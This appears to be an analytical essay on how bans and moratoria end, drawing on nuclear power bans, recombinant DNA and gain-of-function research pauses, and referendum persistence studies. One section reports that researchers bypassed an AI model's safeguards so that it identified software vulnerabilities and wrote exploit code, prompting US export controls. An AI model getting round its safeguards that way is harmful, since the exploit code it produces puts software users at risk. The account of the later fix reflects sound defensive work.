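In 1987 Illinois banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. For decades the ban cost the state almost nothing, because electricity demand was flat, natural gas became cheap, and nobody wanted to build reactors there. Even existing reactors needed subsidies to stay open. In 2016 the owner of two Illinois plants announced that it would close them, and the state agreed to pay about $235 million a year to keep them running (Fabian 2026, *From uncertainty to vitality*).

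Then demand for electricity rose. Illinois data centers used about 7 million megawatt-hours in 2023, or 6 percent of the state's electricity. Projections of their future use by the consulting firm Synapse ranged from 9.6 million to 220 million megawatt-hours, the latter nearly twice what the whole state used in 2023. WVIK's *Clock ticks on lifting Illinois' nuclear moratorium* (2025) describes a study that projected demand would exceed supply by 2030.

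Illinois lifted its ban on new nuclear reactors in two steps. In August 2023 Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a bill to end the ban, warning that large reactors were so expensive that customers would have to bail them out. Later that year he signed a law allowing only small reactors. Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that the legislature voted for full repeal in October 2025, by 37 to 22 in the senate and 70 to 37 in the house. Pritzker signed the bill on January 8, 2026, and it took effect on June 1.

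The ban was supposed to end once the United States had a permanent repository for high-level waste, which it still did not have. State senator Sue Rezin, a longtime opponent of the ban, credited the repeal to rising prices, warnings from grid operators and growing demand from data centers and factories. Pritzker's objection in 2023 had also been about money. Illinois is therefore strong evidence for the cost view, although legislators acted on a forecast shortage rather than an actual one.

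Olson's theory explains some of the politics. Constellation owns all eleven of the state's operating reactors and had obvious reasons to want the option of building more. It also has a 20-year contract to sell power from one plant to Meta. But the coalition behind the bill was much broader. *Pritzker signs major energy reform bill amid projected shortages* (Dougherty, 2026) lists environmental, labor and consumer groups among the supporters, while business groups and Republicans objected, mainly to a new charge on customers for battery storage. The repeal was one provision in a large energy law, so the votes do not clearly show how much support nuclear power had.

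As with offshore drilling, repealing the ban could not quickly fix the problem that led to the repeal. State agencies expected shortfalls to raise costs within three to five years, but a recent reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had taken ten years to build. The next unit there was the last large American reactor to begin operating before the repeal.

Belgium's ban on nuclear power weakened over many years before it ended. The *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production* (2003) prohibited new plants and required existing ones to close after 40 years, between 2015 and 2025. In 2013 and 2015, parliament postponed some of the closures. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices in 2022, a government that included two green parties agreed to keep two reactors running until 2035. In May 2025, under a new coalition, parliament repealed the core of the act by 102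 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

Nuclear plants supplied around 40 percent of Belgium's electricity, according to the German broadcaster DW, so closing them all would have been expensive. A change of government also mattered. Belga's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans* notes that two parties in the new coalition had long wanted full repeal. The greens, who voted against repeal, had left office.

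Engie, the French company that owns the reactors, did not lead the push for repeal, though it might have been expected to. It has been negotiating since April 2026 to sell all seven to the state. When the talks went badly, Prime Minister Bart De Wever prepared draft laws to force a sale, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). In November the two sides moved their target date to December 12, World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports. The Belgian case therefore supports the claim that bans fall when they become costly to keep, but not the claim that this happens through a few well-organized firms, because politicians acted for a large public that was worried about its energy supply.

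Sweden's phase-out began with a referendum in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot involved eventually giving up nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline. Sweden closed one reactor in 1999 and another in 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and a later vote lifted the limit of ten reactors, effective at the start of 2024. By 2025 Sweden was planning new plants, according to DW.

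Climate policy had strengthened the case for nuclear power, because closing reactors makes it harder to cut emissions. Yet nobody built a replacement reactor after the 2010 vote, and between 2015 and 2020 the owners closed four more reactors because they were losing money. The ban was evidently costing the industry little when Swedish politicians lifted it. They may have been looking further ahead than the industry, but the case does not fit well with a simple explanation based on rising costs.

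Switzerland has voted on new nuclear plants several times. In 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, 54.5 percent of voters approved a ten-year moratorium on them. It expired in 2000, and in 2003, 58.4 percent rejected a proposal to extend it. Opinion turned again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and in 2017, 58.2 percent approved an energy law that banned new plants. In 2024 the government said it wanted to lift that ban, citing security of electricity supply, and in 2025 it sent parliament a bill.

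Until 2017, Swiss votes on nuclear power followed nuclear accidents more closely than energy prices. Voters backed restrictions within several years of each disaster and rejected them when the most recent one was 17 years past. Fading attention explains this pattern at least as well as cost does. Only the latest proposal, which followed the European energy crisis of 2022, looks like a response to cost.

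Denmark is also reconsidering nuclear power after banning it for 40 years. Its parliament has approved a study of the technology, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*.

Germany kept its nuclear phase-out even when energy costs rose sharply. A 2002 law banned new plants and limited the life of existing ones. Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010, but reversed the decision months later, after the Fukushima accident, and set the end of 2022 as the final deadline. When Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany in 2022, the country faced one of the sharpest rises in energy costs of any large economy. The government let the last three reactors run three and a half months past the deadline, and they closed on April 15, 2023.

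Public opinion does not explain why Germany went ahead with the nuclear phase-out, since most Germans wanted to keep a technology that had just become more valuable. A poll for the broadcaster ARD that month found that 59 percent thought the exit was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right. Two years later, a poll reported by DW found that 55 percent favored reversing the policy.

Part of the explanation is that the three reactors supplied only about 6 percent of German electricity, so the country gave up less than Belgium would have. The companies that owned the reactors were not asking to keep them running. They had spent a decade preparing to close them, and in 2021 the state had agreed to pay about €2.4 billion in compensation. The Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, were in the government and had made ending nuclear power a central goal.

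### The export controls of June 2026

The shortest recent case involves two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for cyberdefense. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

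These were security controls on two products from one company, not a typical moratorium. They had no expiry date, did not stop anyone from developing AI, and came from officials rather than a public campaign.

The administration cited national security. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared hostile users would do the same. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

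In late June, the US government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell officials when it finds misuse of its models, to look for and fix security weaknesses, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

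According to the official account, the controls ended because Anthropic had fixed the problem. Cost could also have played a part. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to fight a shutdown of its best product. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who also mentioned rivalry, as saying that the government's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". But Lutnick gave this as a benefit of the agreement, and neither side said that commercial pressure or foreign competition had forced the government to lift the controls.

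### Costly bans that held

The main objection to the cost view is that some expensive restraints have lasted for decades. AI Impacts collects examples, the largest of which is nuclear power in the United States. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, projected that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Regulation made new plants so expensive that companies started almost none after 1978, and the country went without a large amount of power for some 45 years.

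The essay's other examples include experiments to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which opposition from scientists and activists has largely stopped without any law against them. They also include vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which could have saved time during the Covid-19 pandemic but which regulators almost never allow. Several of these restraints are not strictly bans, but they are still evidence against the idea that a valuable technology always returns.

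The best reply is that a ban falls only when it hurts someone who can do something about it. Cheaper electricity in 1995 would have helped millions of Americans a little each, and few of them knew they were missing it. The people a faster vaccine would have saved could not lobby for it, because nobody could have known in advance who they were. Under Olson's argument, such losses produce little pressure, however large they are in total. The American companies that might have built reactors could usually burn gas or coal instead and pass the cost on to their customers.

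Illinois fits this reply well. Nobody seriously challenged its ban for decades, but it became a problem once data center operators, utilities and a worried governor could all see what they might lose because of it.

The reply can easily become circular, though, because defenders of the reply can infer from a ban's fall that the cost had reached someone powerful, and from its survival that it had not. To avoid this, they would have to identify the losers and measure their losses before the outcome is known. In Germany in 2022, the losers were easy to identify, since chemical companies and other heavy users of energy are few, rich and well organized. Business groups publicly asked the government to keep the last reactors running, but the government closed them.

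## The view that bans end because the risk has been assessed

Officials who lift a ban often say that the danger is now under control. The Interior Department said so when it let deepwater drilling resume in 2010, and the US government gave much the same reason for lifting its controls on Anthropic's models in 2026. Such statements suit the officials who make them, but they are sometimes true, and in those cases the ban has served its purpose.

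People who take this view see a moratorium as time to do research and build protections. If the danger turns out to be small or controllable, the activity resumes under suitable rules. This isn't erosion of the ban, because its supporters wanted it to end this way.

If bans end because people learn more about the risk, some controls should remain after a ban is lifted and loosen gradually as results come in. Bad results should prolong a ban or make it permanent, since an assessment means little if approval is its only possible outcome.

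### From one experiment to a worldwide halt

The best-known example is the halt on research with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, suggested to a graduate student, Janet Mertz, that they join DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 can cause tumors in hamsters, and other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

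Mertz described the plan in June 1971 during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her classmates and instructors worried, according to Cook-Deegan, that the bacteria might copy harmful genes and pass them on. One instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to argue against the experiment. Berg and Mertz dropped it, although no rule required them to.

The worry returned in 1973, when Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to splice genes in bacteria with a method that many laboratories could copy. After a conference that June, its two chairs asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on safety. The Academy set one up with Berg as chair, and in July 1974 the committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including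 tumor viruses, into bacteria.

The committee also said the halt should last until someone had evaluated the hazards better, or until there were adequate methods to keep the molecules from spreading. Either condition was enough to end the halt, which turned out to matter a great deal.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They voted to lift most of the halt, against strong opposition from a minority. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group with precautions, many of which laboratories already used for highly infectious germs. Herzog and Parson note that the participants still ruled out splicing DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing spliced organisms in batches of more than ten liters.

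Nobody learned much about how dangerous the spliced bacteria were during the halt, which lasted about seven months. It ended because the participants thought they could contain the bacteria, partly by using strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The experiments that measured the danger came after the work had resumed, so much of the learning followed the ban even in the case people usually cite as the model of learning.

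### Guidelines, Cambridge and the relaxations

The day the conference ended, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted Asilomar's draft statement as interim rules. Its full guidelines, issued in June 1976, were stricter, with four levels of laboratory containment and an outright ban on some experiments.

NIH chose not to make the guidelines binding regulations, because it wanted to issue them quickly and be able to change them. Formally, they covered only federally funded research. Most private biotechnology firms followed them anyway, partly because Congress was considering stricter legislation.

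The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was unwilling to leave the matter to NIH. In July 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, the council imposed a three-month moratorium on that kind of work, which it later extended. The city asked a board of local residents, none of them specialists in the field, to assess the danger. The board listened to scientists on both sides for several months and recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra local safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977 after a rancorous debate.

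The people who ended the Cambridge moratorium had no careers in gene splicing and would have shared the danger if something had escaped. Mayor Alfred Vellucci was still unhappy, and in March 1977 he went to Washington to complain that the National Academy had not invited him to its meeting on the research and to ask who was going to control it. Two bills to regulate the research were before Congress by then, and members introduced fourteen more over the next few years. Most observers expected one to pass, but none did.

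In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. After decades in laboratories, it could no longer compete in the human gut. The same year, biologists discovered that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they usually cannot make a working protein from an animal gene in its natural form.

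NIH scientists then tested a risk close to the one first feared in 1971. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

NIH loosened the guidelines in steps. The first major revision came in December 1978 and took effect the next month. Others followed in 1980 and 1981, and by 1982 NIH had exempted most work with K-12 and replaced its outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. Herzog and Parson report that millions of experiments since then have led to no hazardous incident, which supports these decisions.

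NIH could respond to the evidence because its rules were easy to change. Its policy on inherited changes to human genes was also easy to change, since its committee had announced only that it would not "at present" consider proposals to make them. Germany made such changes a crime. When researchers proposed a way to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease in 1995, the American committee could have allowed it by announcing a new policy, but the German parliament would have had to amend a criminal law. Even extensive new knowledge about a risk can have no effect on a ban if nobody has the authority to act on it or if acting is too much trouble.

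Some controls on gene splicing have lasted for half a century. In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace its gene-splicing guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gives the background. The proposal was still under consideration in late November.

### What the critics said

The critics of Asilomar had a strong case that its scope was too narrow. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, so the participants discussed only accidents. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons program that would use genetic engineering, and laboratory containment could not have helped against it. In 1980 the leaders of Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organizations wrote to President Carter that "no government agency or committee is currently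 exercising adequate oversight or control".

They also objected that scientists were judging their own field. Berg, whose experiment had started the worry, led the committee that proposed the halt. He also led the group that organized the conference that ended it. NIH funded the research and wrote its rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard, a scientist on the NIH committee that drew up the guidelines, thought the dangers were "imaginary".

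Gene splicing was also becoming commercially valuable when the rules were relaxed. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with the technique. University researchers announced the cloning of the rat insulin gene in May 1977, and Genentech and its partners had bacteria making human insulin in 1978. The largest relaxations of the rules came between 1978 and 1982, so someone who thinks that bans end when they become costly could reasonably claim gene splicing as an example.

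The defenders' answer about scope was fair but incomplete. A few days' discussion could settle a narrow question about containment, while a debate about the future of human heredity might never have ended. Other people did take up the wider questions later. The religious leaders' letter helped prompt a report from a presidential commission, and from 1984 an NIH group worked on how to review proposals for gene therapy in patients, producing guidance with more than a hundred questions for researchers. But the NIH group's work came a decade after the halt and still did not deal with weapons.

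Defenders could answer the charge of self-interest by pointing out that biologists had raised the alarm themselves, even though doing so set back their own work somewhat. The NIH director also insisted on public hearings over the objections of scientists. Cook-Deegan credits the NIH committee's later success partly to its open meetings and its members from law, ethics and consumer advocacy.

Commercial pressure is harder to rule out. It did not always favor looser rules, since companies that feared legislation had good reason to look careful. New evidence also explains the timing of the first big revision at least as well as commercial pressure does, because the revision came after both the Falmouth meeting and the discovery about animal genes. The safety record since then cannot show that the decisions were impartial, but it makes it hard to argue that NIH gave up necessary protections for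 profit. The complaint about scope has held up much better than the complaint about commercial pressure.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a germ deadlier or better at spreading. Supporters of these experiments hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that such an experiment could start a pandemic.

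In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In January 2012 flu researchers declared a 60-day halt to the work so that they could explain its benefits and governments could decide what to do. The halt lasted a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government published new rules on February 21, 2013, a month after the halt ended.

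As in 1974, scientists declared the halt themselves, and it ended when they thought suitable precautions were available. But it covered a single virus, and its organizers were mostly people who did the research. It did not require anyone to check whether the critics were right, and it produced no agreed estimate of the risk.

The feared outcome of gene splicing was an accident, and experiments could show that it was very unlikely. The bird flu researchers, by contrast, were trying to make a virus that spreads more easily, so a successful experiment could not show that the virus was harmless. The remaining debate was about whether the virus would escape and whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

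Nobody could answer those questions with much precision. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading critic of the research, and a colleague estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, replied that he calculated the risk at less than once in 33 billion years. They disagreed about which past accidents were relevant, how well modern precautions work and what an escaped virus would do. Stopping the work for a year would not by itself bring such different estimates closer together.

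### The funding pause and the rules that followed

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2014, after a series of mistakes in American government laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved altered viruses, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories don't have accidents.

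In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Unlike the bird flu halt, an outside authority imposed this pause and set a definite condition for ending it. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy. NIH exempted some of the affected projects during the pause.

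NIH commissioned a long formal assessment from a consulting firm, completed in 2016. The government's biosecurity advisers drew on it for their recommendations and concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was worrying enough to need extra review. But there was little data on how often people make mistakes in high-security laboratories, one of the main things people needed to know.

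The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December, when the health department adopted a review process. Under this process, a department panel would examine projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic germ before the government funded them. The panel worked largely in private. When the public learned in early 2019 that it had approved two bird flu projects, critics complained that they could not see its reasons. The pause had ended more or less as planned, but outsiders still had no good way to judge whether the new controls worked.

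Covid-19 turned this specialist argument into a national one. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. The United States had helped fund experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19, and NIH had decided that this work did not need the special review. Whatever the pandemic's origin, many people concluded that the 2017 rules gave too much discretion to the agency funding the research.

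The next attempt, in May 2024, came close to settling the dispute. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) traces the new rules to the pandemic and concerns about Wuhan, and says they were narrower than an earlier proposal. According to NIH, they covered a much longer list of germs than before and gave researchers and their institutions new duties. Lipsitch gave them an A minus, although he wanted more openness about which projects the government was reviewing. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful research, also welcomed them.

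The 2024 rules, due to take effect on May 6, 2025, were never properly tested. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federally funded research that could make a germ or toxin more dangerous, and called for a new policy within 120 days (University of Minnesota, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*). On May 7, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 rules and stopped accepting applications for the research (NIH, *Implementation Update*). In June it began suspending or terminating projects and said it would consider no exceptions, a stricter approach than in 2014 (NIH).

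### From a pause to a prohibition

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop useful work that was not very risky. The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

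A United States Government (2026) document forbids federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. To meet the definition, the work must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, which include making a germ spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. It must also be capable of seriously harming society. If it is unclear whether a project meets the definition, a new independent board has to review it and confirm that it does not.

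How much research the policy stops depends largely on how officials read it. Its opening rules out such research "in any circumstance", on the grounds that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. A footnote to the definition, however, calls for weighing the benefits for vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Officials could use the opening to stop a great deal of ordinary work on infections, or the footnote to let risky work through. The policy covers only federally funded research, although officials are to look for ways to control private research as well.

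Scientists on both sides had concerns about the policy. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said that its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", and Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

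Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the 2025 suspension will end once agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review arrangements. The paused projects can then go through review. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline either passed on November 17, 2026, or falls on January 16, 2027. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still described the projects as paused.

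The suspension affected about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it an odd target for a policy about pandemics.

This pause is turning into a standing ban on the work that officials judge most dangerous. An assessment could lead to such a ban by finding that the risk is too high, but the policy cites no new assessment, and its central conclusion was already in the 2025 order.

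### Telling learning from erosion

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any ban that has ended:

1. Did its authors state the termination conditions in advance, and did events meet them?
2. Did anyone produce new evidence about the danger, or a new way to control it, while the ban was in force or before the rules loosened?
3. Did outsiders accept the result, especially people who had nothing to gain from lifting the ban?

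The conditions for ending a ban need to be set in advance because almost any ending can look planned afterwards. Requiring evidence guards against conditions that are too easy to meet, such as holding a meeting. It also helps to have outsiders check the evidence, since the people who collect it often want to resume the work.

| Case | Conditions stated in advance | New evidence or controls | Acceptance by outsiders |
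|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing halt, 1974–75 | Yes, better evaluation or adequate containment | New containment methods, little on the hazards | Disputed at first; Cambridge residents accepted the work in 1977 |
| Looser gene-splicing rules, 1978–82 | No fixed thresholds | Yes, from several kinds of research | Mostly, though some critics objected |
| Bird flu halt, 2012–13 | Loosely, time for discussion and rules | New rules, no agreed risk estimate | No |
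| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Yes, an assessment and a new policy | Formal assessment with poor accident data | Partly |
| US suspension, from 2025 | Yes, a policy, guidance and review | No new assessment cited | No, with objections from both sides |

Gene splicing fits this view best, but only if its two rows are counted together. The bird flu halt fits worst, which is consistent with the dispute's return within two years. The funding pause had clear conditions and met them, but did not settle the argument. This suggests that acceptance by outsiders matters too. The 2024 rules had won support from both critics and defenders of the research, but the government dropped them before anyone could find out whether they worked.

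The same questions help classify how bans in other fields ended. Illinois repealed its ban on new reactors without waiting for the nuclear waste solution that the ban required, so the repeal was erosion, even if it was sensible energy policy. Congress let its ban on offshore drilling lapse in 2008 because of high oil prices, and nobody claimed to have learned that spills were less harmful. Virginia's ban on police facial recognition is a less clear case. The ban set no conditions for ending it, but legislators had some new evidence that the software had improved.

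A ban can also become permanent without anyone learning more about the risk. The ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea became permanent even though experts had found no evidence of significant harm. The objection that ending a ban is illegitimate if the decision ignores the evidence applies equally to extending one.

The test has limits. Somebody has to decide which outsiders count, and a determined opponent can always refuse to accept a result. The test also works poorly for moral objections. In 1974 Congress barred most federal research on living fetuses until a national commission had made recommendations. The commission heard from both sides and recommended allowing most of the research under conditions, and the government adopted most of its rules. The moratorium ended as Congress had intended, but better information did not address the objections of opponents who thought the research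 was wrong, and Congress was banning it again by 1985.

A moratorium can also fail to end in an orderly way for purely administrative reasons. The commission's rules relied on the ethics board that closed in 1980, and the American projects paused in 2025 cannot resume until a new review board is operating.

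## The view that bans outlast the concern that produced them

Some people think most bans last because nobody gets around to lifting them, even if most people would no longer vote for them. Lifting a ban takes votes, time and political favors, and at any given moment few people care enough to try. A government can similarly keep research suspended for years without deciding anything if it never fills the seats on a review board.

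Like the argument from fading attention, this view assumes that the public loses interest. But the people who want the banned activity back may lose interest too, or fail to get anyone else to listen. If so, bans should last long after the news coverage stops, and should end only after something has put them back on the agenda.

### What happened to policies that barely passed

The best evidence comes from American referendums. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff 2023) summarizes a study from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff's doctoral work at Stanford. He traced more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900 and checked which were in force in later decades. In a post announcing the paper, he gave the example that Oregon had an income tax in 2023 and neighboring Washington did not, apparently because of choices made almost a century earlier.

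Freitas-Groff looked only at referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50 percent. Popular measures pass by wide margins and would probably be law today even if they had failed at the first vote, so their survival shows little about the effect of passing. A measure that wins 50.4 percent of the vote is about as popular as one that wins 49.6 percent, and turnout or bad weather may account for the difference, but only the first becomes law. If narrow winners are in force much more often decades later, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in the outcome at the threshold.

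The effect of passing a measure, t years later, is:

E(t) = P(in force after t years, if it barely passed) − P(in force after t years, if it barely failed)

After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers, so E(100) is about 40 percentage points. Out of every 100 such policies, roughly 40 would be law a century later whether they narrowly won or lost, 20 would not be law in either case, and the other 40 would be law only if they had won the close vote.

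Many of the defeated measures became law because their supporters tried again, mostly within the first few years or decades. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study referendums on preserving land. Municipalities where a measure barely failed later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than those where one barely passed.

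Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of passing a policy has a half-life of about 50 years. If the effect kept halving at that rate, it would be 25 points after a century, so the decline must slow. He concludes that passing a policy probably keeps it in place for at least 100 extra years on average. Charities that estimate the value of political campaigns had usually assumed about five extra years.

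The figure of 100 years should be treated with some caution because part of it is extrapolated. If the effect starts at 100 points, falls to 50 after 50 years and to 40 after a century, it adds at most about 60 years within that century. Only measures that voters decided before the mid-1920s are old enough to have hundred-year results. When a reader objected that the estimate was too high, Freitas-Groff conceded that 50 to 100 years might be reasonable, but he still thought five or ten was far too low.

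### Why the policies lasted

Old policies don't seem to survive just because they are too unimportant to repeal. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance on a five-point scale and looked at official forecasts of its impact on public budgets. Neither measure predicted how long the effect lasted. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislators often repeal those.

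He also found no evidence that voters change their minds once a policy is in place, or that policies build up their own support. The explanation that fitted best was declining salience. People tend to hold a referendum when interest in an issue is unusually high, so interest usually drifts back towards its normal level afterwards. With few people thinking about the policy, nobody organizes another vote. Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile from the university's social science institute, describes a game-theoretic model he built around these changes in political interest.

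If that is right, policies that stay in the public eye should be less secure. The effect was indeed smaller for measures that got more news coverage before the election season and for those that directly affected more people, though Freitas-Groff describes the difference as not hugely dramatic. He concludes in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, that many policies are in place or not "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences".

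### How far the study applies to bans

The study covers policies of every kind, and Freitas-Groff says he has too few cases in any one area to tell whether the results differ for, say, pollution rules. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional laws, state laws and foreign referendums. In Congress, though, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. In a simulation from a later version of the paper, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support, since popular measures tend to pass eventually anyway.

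More importantly, he compared proposals that passed with proposals that failed and did not measure how long temporary bans last. The results apply most directly to standing bans, since a moratorium with an end date can expire without being repealed.

Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. A ban full of exceptions would therefore count as in force, and San Francisco's ban on facial recognition would count the same now as it did in 2019. The study is good evidence that legislators and voters seldom repeal policies outright, but it can't show how much policies are narrowed while they remain in force.

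Bans on frightening technologies also tend to follow heavy news coverage, and policies adopted that way were less persistent in his data. He also suspects that technological change is now more likely than politics to make a policy irrelevant. A technology ban will therefore probably be less persistent than the study's headline result implies, though it should still last far longer than five years.

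### Who can block a repeal

Inattention is only one reason bans last. Some bans have determined opponents who get a hearing but still lose because too many other people have to agree to lifting the ban. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for any person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. A president, a chamber of a legislature and a party in a coalition government can all be veto players.

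Suppose we can place every possible policy on a line from 0, no ban, to 10, a total ban. Each veto player has a favorite point i and prefers whatever is closest to it. The players will replace the current policy q with a new policy x only if, for every one of them:

|x − i| < |q − i|

Suppose the current ban sits at 6 on a scale where higher numbers are stricter, and three veto players prefer 2, 5 and 8. The player at 8 will reject any loosening and the other two will reject any tightening, so the ban stays at 6. The same holds for any starting point between 2 and 8. If the player at 8 loses its veto, the other two can agree to loosen the ban to any point between 4 and 6. Something like this happened in Belgium, where the green parties left office before parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out.

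Many actors in American government can block a change in policy. Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* adds that a party which passed a law will usually resist repeal, even if repeal would improve matters, to protect its reputation and deny its rivals a win. Roosevelt Institute's *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* argues more broadly that the system favors inaction over change. That bias makes bans hard to pass as well as to repeal.

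Blocking power can even create a ban. In 1999 twelve European Union governments announced that they would suspend approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules. They had enough votes to stop any approval, so the result was a de facto moratorium, although the EU has always denied this. New rules in 2001 and 2003 included ways around a deadlock, and the first approval followed in April 2004. Herzog and Parson note that the conflict among the governments continued, so the main change was in their ability to block approvals.

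Prohibition is a reason not to rely too much on this theory. The Eighteenth Amendment wrote a ban on alcoholic drinks into the US Constitution, so repeal needed two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Repeal still succeeded in 1933, less than 14 years after the ban took effect. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, examine it as one of three memorable drives to repeal measures that Congress had passed. Veto players protect a ban only while at least one of them wants to keep it, and strong enough opposition can win them all over.

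### Dumping radioactive waste at sea

A ban can also last because people come to see the activity as something respectable governments don't do. Political scientists call this expectation a norm. With a norm, unlike with inertia, people still care enough to object when someone breaks it. Herzog and Parson think the voluntary moratoria on nuclear testing created such a norm.

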